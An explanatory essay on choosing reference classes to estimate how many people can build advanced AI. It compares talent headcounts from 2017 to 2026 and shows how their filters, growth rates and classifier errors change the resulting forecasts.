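# Reference classes for estimating how many people can develop advanced AI

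## What is being counted, and how a reference class shapes the answer

Estimates of how many people could develop advanced artificial intelligence range from under a thousand to several million. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, agreed in an interview for The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024) that fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time. *The AI Workforce*, an analysis of profiles on the professional network LinkedIn, classes seven in every thousand members as AI engineering talent, as of 2024. If that share still holds for the 1.3 billion members in LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026), it comes to roughly nine million people.

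Most of the gap comes from whom the figures cover. Rao was speaking of the researchers whom the leading AI companies compete to hire. The larger figure includes any LinkedIn member who lists two skills from a set that includes model training and large language models, or who holds or has held a job such as AI engineer. Forecasters use such figures to predict when advanced AI will arrive and to judge how likely it is that somebody will misuse the ability to build it. Two forecasters who start from a thousand people and nine million people may reach the same forecast or differ by a factor of thousands, depending on how they use the number.

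### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the group of people, organisations or past events from which a forecaster takes a base rate to apply to the case in question. The base rate is how often something happens among members of the class over a stated period.

The argument for starting from base rates comes from research on how people forecast. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff's 2023 collection of reference classes for the risks of AI, cites two sources for it. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it.

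Every case belongs to many reference classes, which can give different probabilities. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a customer will die within the next year. She is a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons. Suppose 3 in 1,000 women of her age die in a year, 8 in 1,000 smokers of her age, and 1 in 1,000 marathon runners of her age (these figures are invented). The insurer then has three different estimates of her risk. It could look only at 50-year-old women who both smoke and run marathons, but there are so few of them that the records contain almost no data on how often they die. Narrowing the class makes its members more like her, but it also makes the estimate less reliable because there are fewer people to count.

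Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1866, and for a long time most writers considered it a problem only for frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that the rival theories have the same problem. Defining probability by dividing the possibilities into equally likely cases requires choosing how to divide them, and defining it as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result requires choosing how to describe the set-up. A theory on which probabilities are personal degrees of belief can avoid the problem if it requires only that those beliefs be consistent, but Hájek objects that it then gives no reason to let probability guide action.

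Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The customer has one chance of death given that she is a 50-year-old smoker and another given that she is a 50-year-old runner, but she has no unconditional chance of death. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one, though the insurer still has to decide what premium to charge.

If two pricing methods disagree about many of an insurer's thousands of customers, the insurer will soon learn from the deaths among them that at least one method is wrong. AI forecasters have much less evidence to check against, because few people and organisations have built leading AI models and the events that matter most have not happened. Their choice of reference class therefore rests more on argument than on checking, and it changes the result greatly. Freitas-Groff found that different ways of combining and interpreting reference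 classes gave starting probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Critics call the resulting debate "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it, and the argument ends up where it would have been without any classes. Freitas-Groff grants part of this but replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, that the spread of frequencies is informative, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. For example, someone who relies on what humans did to other animal species should worry more than someone who relies on recalls of faulty products.

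Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* dealt with the same difficulty by using several reference classes to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The estimates were at least 1% based on ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, at most 9% based on technologies that transformed work and society, and 6% based on famous mathematical conjectures. Davidson gave the most weight to the ambitious technologies and the least to the conjectures, and acknowledged that the weights were subjective.

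### Four meanings of ability

"Able to develop advanced AI" has no settled meaning. People use it for four different things: discovering new methods, reproducing known ones, contributing to a large team, and adapting an existing model.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the enormous pay offers of 2025 as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" will make the breakthroughs that lead to superintelligence (Ma, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, 2025). In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist recalls a technologist's guess that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor adds that the number has grown since, but that very few people can extend the frontier.

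These are guesses, and probably have to be, since nobody can identify the person with the next big idea in advance. There is also some reason to think that particular individuals matter less than such remarks imply. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies, traced how other organisations acquired models like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. It estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another organisation would have developed a comparable model, or discovered the scaling laws behind it, in about six months (90% interval: 1 to 18 months). This estimate is a judgement from one case, but it suggests that when a few well-equipped laboratories work on similar problems, a discovery may depend less on any particular person than on access to such a laboratory.

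Reproduction means building a system that matches a known one. The builder already knows the goal is achievable and often has a published description to work from. The count depends heavily on how close the match must be. Rethink Priorities defines replication strictly, as training a model from scratch with an identical architecture and coming within 2% of the original's performance on the same tests. By 2022, only one explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 had succeeded, Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the original. But nine other models of similar design and scale had appeared before it through what Rethink Priorities calls incremental research, in which a developer makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. Including them raises the count for the same two years from one to ten.

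Most people who work on frontier models could do neither alone. The core team for GPT-3 had 25 members, by Rethink Priorities' estimate, and the one for OPT-175B had 11. Such teams need more than one kind of skill. Rao told The Verge that scaling a model up takes "infrastructure talent" more than AI talent. The larger counts of the AI workforce mostly measure this third sort of ability, or something looser. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted about 519,000 people in the United States in March 2026 who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. It excluded people who merely use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change, two groups that earlier counts had often included. *Technical Tiers* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, sorted a sample of 1.6 million people in the AI talent pool into non-technical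 staff, software developers and specialists in advanced deep learning.

Dividing such a headcount by the size of a team can overstate the number of possible teams, because some members may need scarce skills. Suppose a team needs 25 people, including four with a skill that only 1,000 people in the world have. Dividing half a million contributors by 25 gives 20,000 teams, but there are only enough people with the scarce skill for 250.

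Adaptation is the least demanding of the four. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has released its trained parameters, and skip the expensive stage. In 2022 Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that the only developers of publicly known GPT-3-like models were companies that work on machine learning and have more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one. It also thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run such a model on their own set-up. It estimated that running one for a day would take $240 of computing and three months' work by one very good computer science graduate. Changing how a model behaves takes more than running it, so the number of people who could adapt one was presumably lower, though still well above the number who could build one.

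### Three kinds of filter

Every estimate identifies people with the relevant ability by using filters, which are conditions a person must meet to be counted. These filters concern skill, computing power or intent.

Skill filters are the most common, because degrees, publications and job titles leave records. Filters on computing power work differently, because the chips nearly always belong to an organisation. In the GPT-3 case studies, computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. For an average project, the total cost of computing was about 16 times the cost of wages (90% interval 3 to 81 times). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the present. It considers three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up: out-inventing them, copying their methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Epoch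 AI doubts that these would close the gap, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

Skill and money for computing can partly substitute for each other. Rethink Priorities estimated that with about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, it estimated, a team could afford more failures and less efficient training, so about four people with two years' collective experience of training large models would be enough. The skill a person needs to qualify therefore depends on the budget. The budget needed also changes over time. The final training run of OPT-175B, two years after GPT-3's, cost about a seventh as much, so more organisations could afford a model of that standard, although the most advanced models had become more expensive.

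Estimates leave out intent more often than any other filter. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and chips for a GPT-3-like model in 2020, but were held back because they had not seen how useful one would be. Epoch AI notes that some AI companies could aim for cheap models instead of the most capable ones. Individuals' goals also differ. Rao described some job candidates as "AGI or bust" and presented Databricks as a place for people who would rather build products.

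Someone who develops a frontier model must have the skill, the computing power and the wish to do it, so a count of the people who meet one of these requirements gives only an upper limit. If 100,000 people have the skill and 5,000 have access to enough computing power, at most 5,000 have both, and the true figure could be far lower. The limit holds only if the count is based on a real requirement. A doctorate is a stand-in for skill, so a count of doctorates misses capable people who never took one. It can also include people who lack the computing power or the wish, so the total may be too low or too high.

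Multiplying shares to get from the upper limit to an estimate works only if the shares are unrelated. Take an invented population of a million technical workers, of whom 1% have the skill and 1% have the computing power. Multiplication gives 100 people with both, but if the organisations with the chips hired only skilled people, there would be 10,000. In practice, skill and computing power are related. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice as much as the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has far less computing power.

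### When the choice of class changes a forecast

With so many defensible ways to draw the pool, a forecast built on one of them might look hopeless. Some of the disagreement cancels out, however. Suppose k new developers of frontier models appeared over some period, and a forecaster assigns them to a class of N people. The base rate is k/N. If the class has M members in the next period, the forecast is

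(k/N) × M = k × (M/N).

When the class has not changed, M equals N and the forecast is k, whether N was a thousand researchers or nine million LinkedIn members. The larger class has a proportionally lower rate, so the size cancels out.

The formula still contains M/N, the factor by which the class has grown. An invented example shows how much this factor can matter. Ten new developers appeared in the past five years. Class A, a narrow group of specialists, had 2,000 members at the start of those years and has 8,000 for the next five. Class B, a broad group of technical workers, grew from 5 million to 7.5 million.

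| Invented example | Members, past five years | Base rate | Members, next five years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 8,000 | 40 |
| Class B | 5,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 7,500,000 | 15 |
| Class A's rate applied to class B | – | 1 in 200 | 7,500,000 | 37,500 |

The forecasts of 40 and 15 differ only because A quadrupled while B grew by half. Using each class's average size over the past five years, instead of its size at the start, changes the forecasts to 16 and 12 if growth was steady. Ten events is also a small sample. If developers appear independently at a steady average rate, a count of ten is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 5 to 18. The table's forecast would then range from 19 to 74 for A and from 7 to 28 for B, so the two overlap.

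Real classes grow at very different speeds. The sources Davidson consulted estimate that the number of AI researchers grows by anywhere from 3% to 21% a year, and Davidson settled on 11%, based on a count of peer-reviewed papers. Over ten years, 3% growth multiplies a class by 1.3 and 21% multiplies it by 6.7. If there were ten new developers in one decade, there would be 13 in the next at the lower rate and 67 at the higher rate.

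Growth in a class raises the forecast only on the assumption that newcomers are as likely to succeed as earlier members were. That assumption is doubtful for classes that people join by describing themselves. The share of LinkedIn members with AI engineering talent rose by 130% between 2016 and 2024, but the fastest-growing engineering skill that members in OECD countries added in 2024 was "Custom GPTs", personalised versions of ChatGPT that users can set up without writing code. A class can grow in this way without adding anyone who could train a frontier model.

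The 37,500 in the last row of the table is a different and far larger error. It comes from applying the success rate of 2,000 specialists to millions of people who mostly lack their skills. The mistake is easy to make when the rate and the headcount come from separate sources, each reasonable in itself and both labelled "AI talent". Applying class B's rate to class A is just as wrong, and gives 0.016 developers in five years, or practically none. If A lies inside B and all ten developers came from A, a forecaster who has to cover the whole of B can split it in two and give each part its own rate. The specialists then account for 40 developers, and the other seven and a half million people have produced none so far.

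## PhDs, conference authors and practitioners: the counts of 2017 to 2020

The growth term M/N is only as reliable as the headcounts used to compute it, and the best-known early headcounts changed their filters almost every year. In 2017 Element AI, a Montreal start-up that sold AI software and services to other companies, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide had the expertise to create machine learning systems. In October 2020 it put the AI workforce at 477,956. The field grew in those three years, but by far less than the roughly fiftyfold increase these two figures imply.

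### Element AI's first figures

Journalists and recruiters widely repeated the figure of 10,000, although the company had not explained where it came from. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) reports that the company explained in February 2018 that it had based the estimate only on a search for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. The explanation came with a new report, which estimated that about 5,000 people were publishing and presenting cutting-edge research, about 22,000 people with doctorates were working on AI, and at most 90,000 people had the right skills if one ignored the date of the doctorate.

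The figure of 22,000 came from LinkedIn. Element AI counted people with a doctorate whose profiles mentioned terms such as deep learning, computer vision or robotics, and who had experience with Python, a general programming language, or with TensorFlow or Theano, two software libraries for building neural networks. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI* gives the exact count as 22,064. It also reports a stricter search, in which Element AI looked for more specialised tools such as Torch and Caffe to exclude people who used "AI" as a buzzword. That search found 6,138 people, fewer than three in ten of the original group.

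Accounts of the date limit conflict. IndustryWeek reports that the doctorate had to date from 2015 or later. BetaKit reports that it had to date from 2015 or earlier, to allow for some years of work experience. The numbers fit IndustryWeek's version better. On BetaKit's version, the 68,000 people added when Element AI lifted the limit would all have finished their doctorates in little more than two years, but Tencent, the Chinese internet company, estimated at the time that universities produced only about 20,000 AI graduates a year at master's and doctoral level combined. However, the search could also have included people with doctorates in physics or statistics, and only BetaKit gives a reason for the limit, so it remains unclear whether the 22,064 were mostly newcomers or included none.

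Roca (2019), in *Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members*, a study from Microsoft and LinkedIn, points out that the European Commission's in-house think tank still used the first estimate, 10,000, in a strategy note of March 2018. Element AI had published its larger numbers the month before.

Element AI also had a commercial reason to prefer small numbers. IndustryWeek wrote that the company's services look more attractive to customers who believe that only companies like Google and Facebook can hire top AI staff. Jean-François Gagné, Element AI's co-founder and chief executive, replied that the shortage was real and was slowing his company's own growth. He said the report was meant to persuade governments and universities to train more people.

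That reply is about motive, and a company can want both more training and more customers. Element AI also disclosed its filters and later published a total more than twenty times as large, which is better evidence in Gagné's favour. The companies behind rival counts had commercial interests too. Tencent's co-author was a recruitment platform. Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company that published a much higher count in 2018, hoped to show customers how much its search engine could find.

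### Tencent's 300,000

Tencent Research Institute's *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a white paper on global AI talent written with the recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin, puts the world total at about 300,000 people, with 200,000 in industry and 100,000 at universities. It came out in December 2017, between Element AI's first two estimates, and its total is thirty times the first of them. IndustryWeek gave Tencent's estimate as 200,000 to 300,000. The lower figure matches the count for industry alone, and the higher one matches the total including universities.

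Most of the university group were students. The institute counted just over 6,000 academics and more than 70,000 master's and doctoral students at 367 universities. It describes the remaining people, roughly 20,000, only as "others".

The industry figure of 200,000 is harder to trace, because the institute published no calculation that derives it from the headcounts it reports. The white paper lists about 78,700 employees at 1,078 American AI start-ups and 39,200 at 592 Chinese ones, and it treats all of them as AI talent. These are whole-company headcounts, so they presumably include accountants and sales staff. The institute itself estimated that the AI research teams of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu, Facebook and Tencent had between 500 and 2,500 people each.

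An article in The Verge, quoted on Slashdot, called the figures "unavoidably speculative" and said the study gave little detail about them. The institute admitted that it had done the work in about two months, that its databases were not censuses, and that it had filled gaps in the data with averages of neighbouring entries.

The white paper also gives a much smaller number, fewer than 1,000, for people able to lead the development of AI. Chen, in *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*, describes them as people considered capable of steering AI research and development. The number matches Rao's 2024 guess of how many people could build a frontier model, but it refers to different people. Tencent Research Institute picked out nearly a thousand leading figures and profiled 359 of them: 204 academics, 81 entrepreneurs, 50 heads of company laboratories and 24 investors. The academics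 had to have published more than 30 papers at top AI conferences since 2006. The investors qualified through their firms' investments in AI, which have little to do with being able to build it.

### From 22,000 to 477,956

Most of the increase in conference authors between Element AI's first and second reports probably came from counting more conferences. The first report drew on three conferences and counted 5,400 authors, while Element AI (2019) drew on 21 and counted 22,400, according to VentureBeat. Element AI's own comparison of 2017 with 2018, which presumably uses the wider set of conferences for both years, shows a rise of only 19%. That implies the 21 conferences had about 18,800 authors in 2017, so adding 18 conferences multiplied the count by about 3.5, while a year's growth multiplied it by 1.19. From 2015 to 2018 the number of authors rose by 36%, or about 11% a year, the same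 rate that Davidson settled on for AI researchers.

The number of AI specialists on LinkedIn rose much faster, by 66%, from 22,064 to 36,524. Some of this growth may be real, since more people may have been moving into applied work than into research. But these specialists identified themselves as such, and Element AI's announcement doesn't mention a doctorate, so the second report may have used a looser filter.

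Element AI deliberately changed the filter in its third report (2020), adding machine learning engineers, technical implementers and data architects because it considered these roles critical for turning a laboratory demonstration into a working product. BetaKit's *Canada punches above its weight with AI researchers in new Element AI* reported a total of 477,956 people, with 61% working on turning AI into products, 38% in engineering and 1% in research.

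If the 36,524 specialists of early 2019 had kept increasing by 66% a year, there would have been about 78,000 by August 2020, or about 47,000 at 19% a year. So at least 400,000 of the people in the 2020 total were included because Element AI counted more kinds of job. The 1% in research comes to about 4,800 people, fewer than the 5,400 conference authors of 2018, although with rounding alone the true figure could be anywhere from 2,400 to 7,200.

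Treating this series as growth would lead to a large error. Going from 22,064 to 477,956 in two and a half years would imply growth by a factor of almost 22, whereas growth of 19% a year gives a factor of about 1.5 over the same period.

Counting more roles still made sense. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019), in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, explain that tools such as TensorFlow had automated parts of the work, so AI teams could hire software engineers with less specialised knowledge than before. Some of the people Element AI added to its count in 2020 could probably do jobs that had needed a specialist five years earlier. The larger total is the better estimate of how many people can help build an AI product. For frontier models, the research share is a better estimate, though it leaves out the engineers such projects also need.

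### Whom each filter includes and leaves out

Other organisations had used looser filters from the start. LinkedIn's own 2017 report counted about 1.9 million AI personnel worldwide, according to TechNode (2017). In December 2018 Diffbot searched CVs, company pages, university directories, scholarly papers and code repositories in several languages. According to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*, Diffbot found 720,325 people with machine learning skills, from engineers who could build entire systems to people who could write code.

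| Count | Counted by | Filter | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Tencent, 2017 | Able to lead the field; includes entrepreneurs and investors | Tencent Research Institute |
| 5,400 | Element AI, 2018 | Publishing and presenting at AI conferences | BetaKit |
| 6,138 | Element AI, 2018 | Doctorate, AI keywords and specialised software tools | BetaKit |
| Under 10,000 | Element AI, 2017 | Active at AI conferences in the past seven years | IndustryWeek |
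| 22,064 | Element AI, 2018 | Doctorate within a date limit, AI keywords and common programming tools | BetaKit |
| 22,400 | Element AI, 2019 | Author at one of 21 conferences in 2018 | VentureBeat |
| 36,524 | Element AI, 2019 | Self-identified AI specialist | Element AI |
| At most 90,000 | Element AI, 2018 | As for 22,064, without the date limit | IndustryWeek |
| 300,000 | Tencent, 2017 | Industry staff, academics and graduate students | Tencent Research Institute |
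| 477,956 | Element AI, 2020 | Research, engineering and product roles | BetaKit |
| 720,325 | Diffbot, 2018 | Machine learning skills, in any public source | Xconomy |
| 1.9 million | LinkedIn, 2017 | "AI personnel" | TechNode |

Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that no single number is correct. They write that the Tencent and Diffbot figures seem to include people with only basic machine learning skills, or just software skills, whereas Element AI tried in 2018 to count people who could contribute to cutting-edge progress.

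Requiring a doctorate removes more people than any other filter. In the white paper's own data, 90% of the 50 heads of AI laboratories at large technology companies had a doctorate, compared with 38% of the founders of leading AI companies and 7.6% of people looking for AI jobs in China. Nearly three in ten of those job seekers fell far short of what employers asked for, but even if none of them held a doctorate, the share among the rest would be only about 11%. A doctorate is therefore a fair proxy for the ability to run a research laboratory but a poor one for the ability to contribute to a team. The filter can also let in the wrong people. As described, Element AI's search did not specify the subject of the doctorate, so a biologist who listed deep learning and Python would have passed.

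A limit on when people earned their doctorates selects by seniority. If Element AI counted only recent doctorates, it left out the experienced researchers who were most likely to lead projects, and if it counted only older ones, it missed recent graduates, who may have known the newest methods best.

Roca found that a LinkedIn search for terms such as "machine learning" would return recruiters, sales staff, public speakers and advocates as well as people who build AI. To separate them from practitioners, Roca trained a program on job advertisements. It misclassified only 8 of 2,858 test cases, but those were also advertisements, and Roca had no correctly labelled member profiles to test it on. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that AI teams also need experts in computing infrastructure and data management. Keyword searches can miss these people because they may describe their work without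 any AI terms.

How many people a programming requirement excludes depends on which tools it lists. Python alone was enough to be counted among the 22,064, but programmers use Python for many purposes, so knowing it is weak evidence of AI work. The specialised tools behind the figure of 6,138 are stronger evidence of practice, but that search also missed anyone who had the skill and did not name the software. Diffbot's chief executive, Mike Tung, argued that this kind of omission is common among leading academics and company experts, because they need a LinkedIn profile less than graduates looking for work do.

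Counting conference authors avoids relying on how people describe themselves, but it favours people whose employers let them publish. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* reports that the number of researchers with machine learning skills at five companies grew by 27% in the year to June 2020, while the American industry's AI publications did not increase. Authorship also doesn't guarantee influence. According to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*, only about 4,000 of the 22,400 authors had done research with a notable impact.

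Language and choice of platform distort the comparison between countries. Element AI's 2018 search of LinkedIn found 9,010 people in the United States, 413 in China and 386 in India, figures that FactorDaily reported along with Gagné's caution about bias in the data. The ratio of the United States to China is about 22 to one, whereas Tencent's figures for start-up staff give two to one. Few people in China used LinkedIn, and the conferences were in English. India had the second-largest pool in the world in LinkedIn's own 2017 count but came tenth in Element AI's search, most likely because Element AI required a doctorate. Diffbot's coverage of China was also poor, and in 2019 Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet produced a credible estimate of the country's AI workforce.

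## Job titles and online profiles: the counts of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers counting AI workers could search hundreds of millions of online profiles and job advertisements, and use language models to help read them. Their data still covered China poorly, and their totals still differ by millions. LinkedIn's measure, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes, implies about 9.8 million people worldwide, while Interface estimated 1.6 million. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimated 519,000 in the United States alone.

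| Count | Area | Data | Who qualifies | Definition from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 9.8 million | World | LinkedIn members' profiles | Anyone with two AI engineering skills, or an AI job now or in the past | *The AI Workforce* |
| About 1.6 million | World, with little of China | 659 million online profiles | Anyone with one AI skill or one AI job title | Interface |
| About 519,000 | United States | Job advertisements, and employment by occupation | Workers who contribute directly to building AI systems | Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita |

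### Seven in every thousand LinkedIn members

Applying LinkedIn's 2024 share of 0.7% to 1.3 billion members gave roughly nine million people. LinkedIn's *Q1 Earnings & Business Highlights* put membership at more than 1.4 billion in October 2026, which raises the estimate to 9.8 million. Because 0.7% is rounded, the estimate could be anywhere from 9.1 to 10.5 million. Rijo (2026) points out in *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired* that LinkedIn was still using 1.3 billion in June and has not explained the increase. Switching to the newer membership figure adds 700,000 people to the AI headcount, more than CSET's entire count for the United States, without any evidence that the new members work in AI.

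The calculation also applies the 2024 share to the 2026 membership. The share grew by about 11% a year between 2016 and 2024. Two more years of growth at that rate would raise the share to 0.86% and the headcount to 12 million.

Some of the skills that qualify a member are much better evidence of technical ability than others. Someone who lists deep learning and TensorFlow has probably trained a model. But *The AI Workforce* also classes "AI Strategy" and "Responsible AI" as engineering skills, and both were among the ten that members in OECD countries added fastest in 2024. A consultant who advises companies on AI policy and lists those two skills would count as AI engineering talent. The OECD's method note, *LinkedIn data*, also puts "artificial intelligence" itself in the engineering group. But in a separate skills ranking, quoted by the trade publication Social Media Today, LinkedIn renamed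 that skill "AI Literacy" because non-technical members were adding it too.

Qualifying through a job has similar problems. LinkedIn treats an occupation as an AI job if AI skills are common among the people in it. Data scientist is one of its examples, but only 52% of American advertisements for data scientists in CSET's data were for AI development. Someone who left such a job years ago still qualifies. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's research on women in AI jobs includes data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from and have a median pay of $51,000. It is unclear whether the OECD measure includes them.

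Many LinkedIn members rarely use the site. In the European Union it has 172 million members but only 55 million monthly users (32%), according to a company filing reported by Social Media Today. If the same proportion held for AI talent worldwide, only 3.1 million of the 9.8 million members would be monthly users. That is probably too low an estimate of the talent pool, because people can work in AI without opening LinkedIn every month, but some of the unused accounts presumably belong to people who have retired or changed field.

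A looser rule gives a much higher number. Rijo reports that 1.2% of LinkedIn members list an AI skill, which comes to about 17 million people. LinkedIn did not explain how it calculated this share, which may include people whose only listed AI skill is using tools such as ChatGPT.

### Interface's 1.6 million and its three tiers

Interface used data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects public professional profiles. Interface first searched the profiles for keywords and later had a language model sort a sample of the people the search found.

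The keyword search dates from October 2024, when Interface was studying the gender gap in AI. The search covered 659 million profiles and kept anyone who had held a job with "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" or "AI" in the title, or who had at least one of 11 skills, such as deep learning or neural networks. It left out terms that brought in the wrong people, such as NLP, which can mean natural language processing but which personal coaches use for neuro-linguistic programming. The search found 1,587,621 people, or 0.24% of the profiles.

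Of these, 63% qualified through skills alone, 26% through a job title alone and 10% through both. About half of the skill matches came from Revelio Labs' algorithm, which predicts skills from the rest of a profile. If the same split holds among people who qualified through skills alone, roughly 500,000 people, or three in ten of the whole pool, were counted only because of a predicted skill, though some of those predictions will be right.

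LinkedIn's count is about six times Interface's. LinkedIn has a little over twice as many members as Interface had profiles, and the share who qualify is nearly three times as large. The share is higher even though LinkedIn requires two skills and Interface requires only one, probably because LinkedIn uses a longer list of skills and a broader definition of an AI job.

In April 2025 Interface sampled 1,000 people from the pool in each of 31 countries (India and the OECD members with enough people to sample). It used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to generate a rationale for each profile and assign the person to a tier. Tier 0 is for people with an interest in AI who have non-technical or unrelated jobs, such as marketing specialists. Tier 1 is for software and data professionals, who may use basic machine learning such as linear regression. Tier 2 is for researchers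 and engineers who develop, apply or study deep learning.

Interface's summary calls the 1.6 million people the "AI talent pool", which would include tier 0, but its account of the data calls them the "global technical AI workforce", which would exclude it. The first description must be the right one. Interface arrived at the total six months before it published the tiers, and the model classified only 31,000 profiles, so Interface could not have removed the non-technical people from the rest.

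Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), an update with data from September 2025, puts just over 17,000 people in Germany in tier 2, more than 75,000 in tier 1 and nearly 25,000 in tier 0. About a fifth of the German pool is therefore non-technical, and just under 15% is in the top tier. If tier 2's share were the same everywhere, it would have about 230,000 people worldwide. The real number is probably lower, because Germany had the fifth-highest share of tier 2 among the 31 countries in the 2025 study, behind South Korea (27%), Israel (23%), Japan and Poland. The United States and India have the largest pools, but the United States had a smaller share than the EU, and India had the smallest of all.

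Coverage also varies by country. Revelio Labs has profiles for the equivalent of 94% of the American labour force but only 25% of the German one, so the German headcounts may be far too low even if the proportions are right. Interface left China out of its 2026 country comparisons because it had too little data on the country.

The update, with data from 17 months after the first set, again found about 1.6 million people worldwide. The number of profiles had fallen from 659 million to 616 million, so the pool's share of profiles grew by roughly 8%, or about 5% a year, compared with 11% a year for LinkedIn's share. Over ten years, a class would grow 1.7-fold at the first rate and 2.8-fold at the second.

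### How labelling errors inflate a small group

Interface tested the language model on 100 profiles that people had classified by hand, and its labels matched theirs for 80. With so few test cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. Interface argues that the errors matter more for individuals than for totals. That holds if the errors cancel out, but for a small group they often don't.

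Suppose that 10% of profiles belong to true specialists and that a classifier mislabels 20% of every group. Out of 1,000 profiles, 100 belong to specialists, and the classifier labels 80 of those correctly. It also mislabels 180 of the other 900 as specialists. The measured share is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26,

or 26%, more than two and a half times the true share. Fewer than a third of the people labelled as specialists really are specialists.

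If p is the true share of specialists, the measured share with these error rates is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is 20% even in a country with no specialists. The measured share would be 23% in a country where 5% are specialists and 35% in one where 25% are. The ranking of the two countries is still correct, which supports Interface's use of its data to compare countries, but a fivefold difference between them shrinks to a factor of about 1.5.

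Interface's errors must follow a different pattern, because Germany's top tier is below 20%. The model probably confuses neighbouring tiers more often than it classifies a marketing specialist as a deep learning engineer. If it correctly classified 80% of top-tier specialists and wrongly placed only 5% of everyone else in that tier, a true share of 10% would be measured as 12.5%. If it wrongly placed about 2% there, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out. Interface reports a single accuracy figure for all three tiers, but correcting its shares would require an error rate for each tier.

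### CSET's count of people who build AI

CSET started from job advertisements instead of profiles. Many researchers count an advertisement as an AI job if it lists at least one AI skill, as Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* does. CSET objected in April 2026 that this rule includes jobs that involve AI only incidentally, and that counting whole occupations includes everyone with a given job title, whatever they work on.

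CSET's experts asked whether each advertised role contributes directly to the technical development of an AI system and whether it requires technical AI skills. A role counted if it clearly made a direct contribution, or if its contribution was doubtful but it clearly required AI skills. A project manager on a team that builds AI therefore counts, but a cloud database administrator does not. These rules are somewhat looser than the written definition, which requires both specialised knowledge and a direct contribution.

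The experts labelled 1,023 advertisements by hand and accepted 230. To label more, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita wrote over 60 automatic rules. Some rules checked for words, so the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted in a job's favour and the title "attorney" counted against it. Others asked a language model a question. Software combined the results into labels for 50,000 advertisements, which the researchers used to train a simpler statistical classifier. They ran the classifier on 484.6 million American advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. It picked out 1.6 million, including 331,445 from 2025, or 0.8% of that year's total.

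To estimate the number of workers from advertisements, they multiplied the share of each occupation's advertisements that were for AI development by the number of people employed in that occupation. An occupation with 100,000 workers and an AI share of 52% would contribute 52,000. The total across all occupations was 519,000 people, about 0.3% of American workers.

This step assumes that AI roles make up the same share of existing jobs as of advertised ones. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI. The assumption would fail where AI roles are growing faster than the rest of an occupation, because growing teams advertise more. If 10,000 of an occupation's 100,000 workers build AI, but those roles account for 30% of its advertisements, the method would give an estimate of 30,000 AI builders. The method could also undercount them, because employers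 don't advertise every job and may instead approach well-known researchers directly.

In its test, the classifier recognised 43 of 45 advertisements for AI development and wrongly accepted 7 of 63 others (11%), for an overall accuracy of 92%. (The published table swaps the sizes of the two groups, but the error rates fit only the sizes given here.) The 11% rate can't apply to American advertisements in general, because the classifier would then have picked out more than 50 million of them. The test advertisements were probably harder to classify than average, because the researchers had sampled extra ones that mention AI.

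The classifier picked out about 1.6 million advertisements, so its rate of false alarms across all advertisements must be below 0.4%. But even a rate of one in a thousand would mean about 480,000 false alarms, or 30% of the advertisements it picked out. A test with 63 negative cases is far too small to tell whether the rate was that high.

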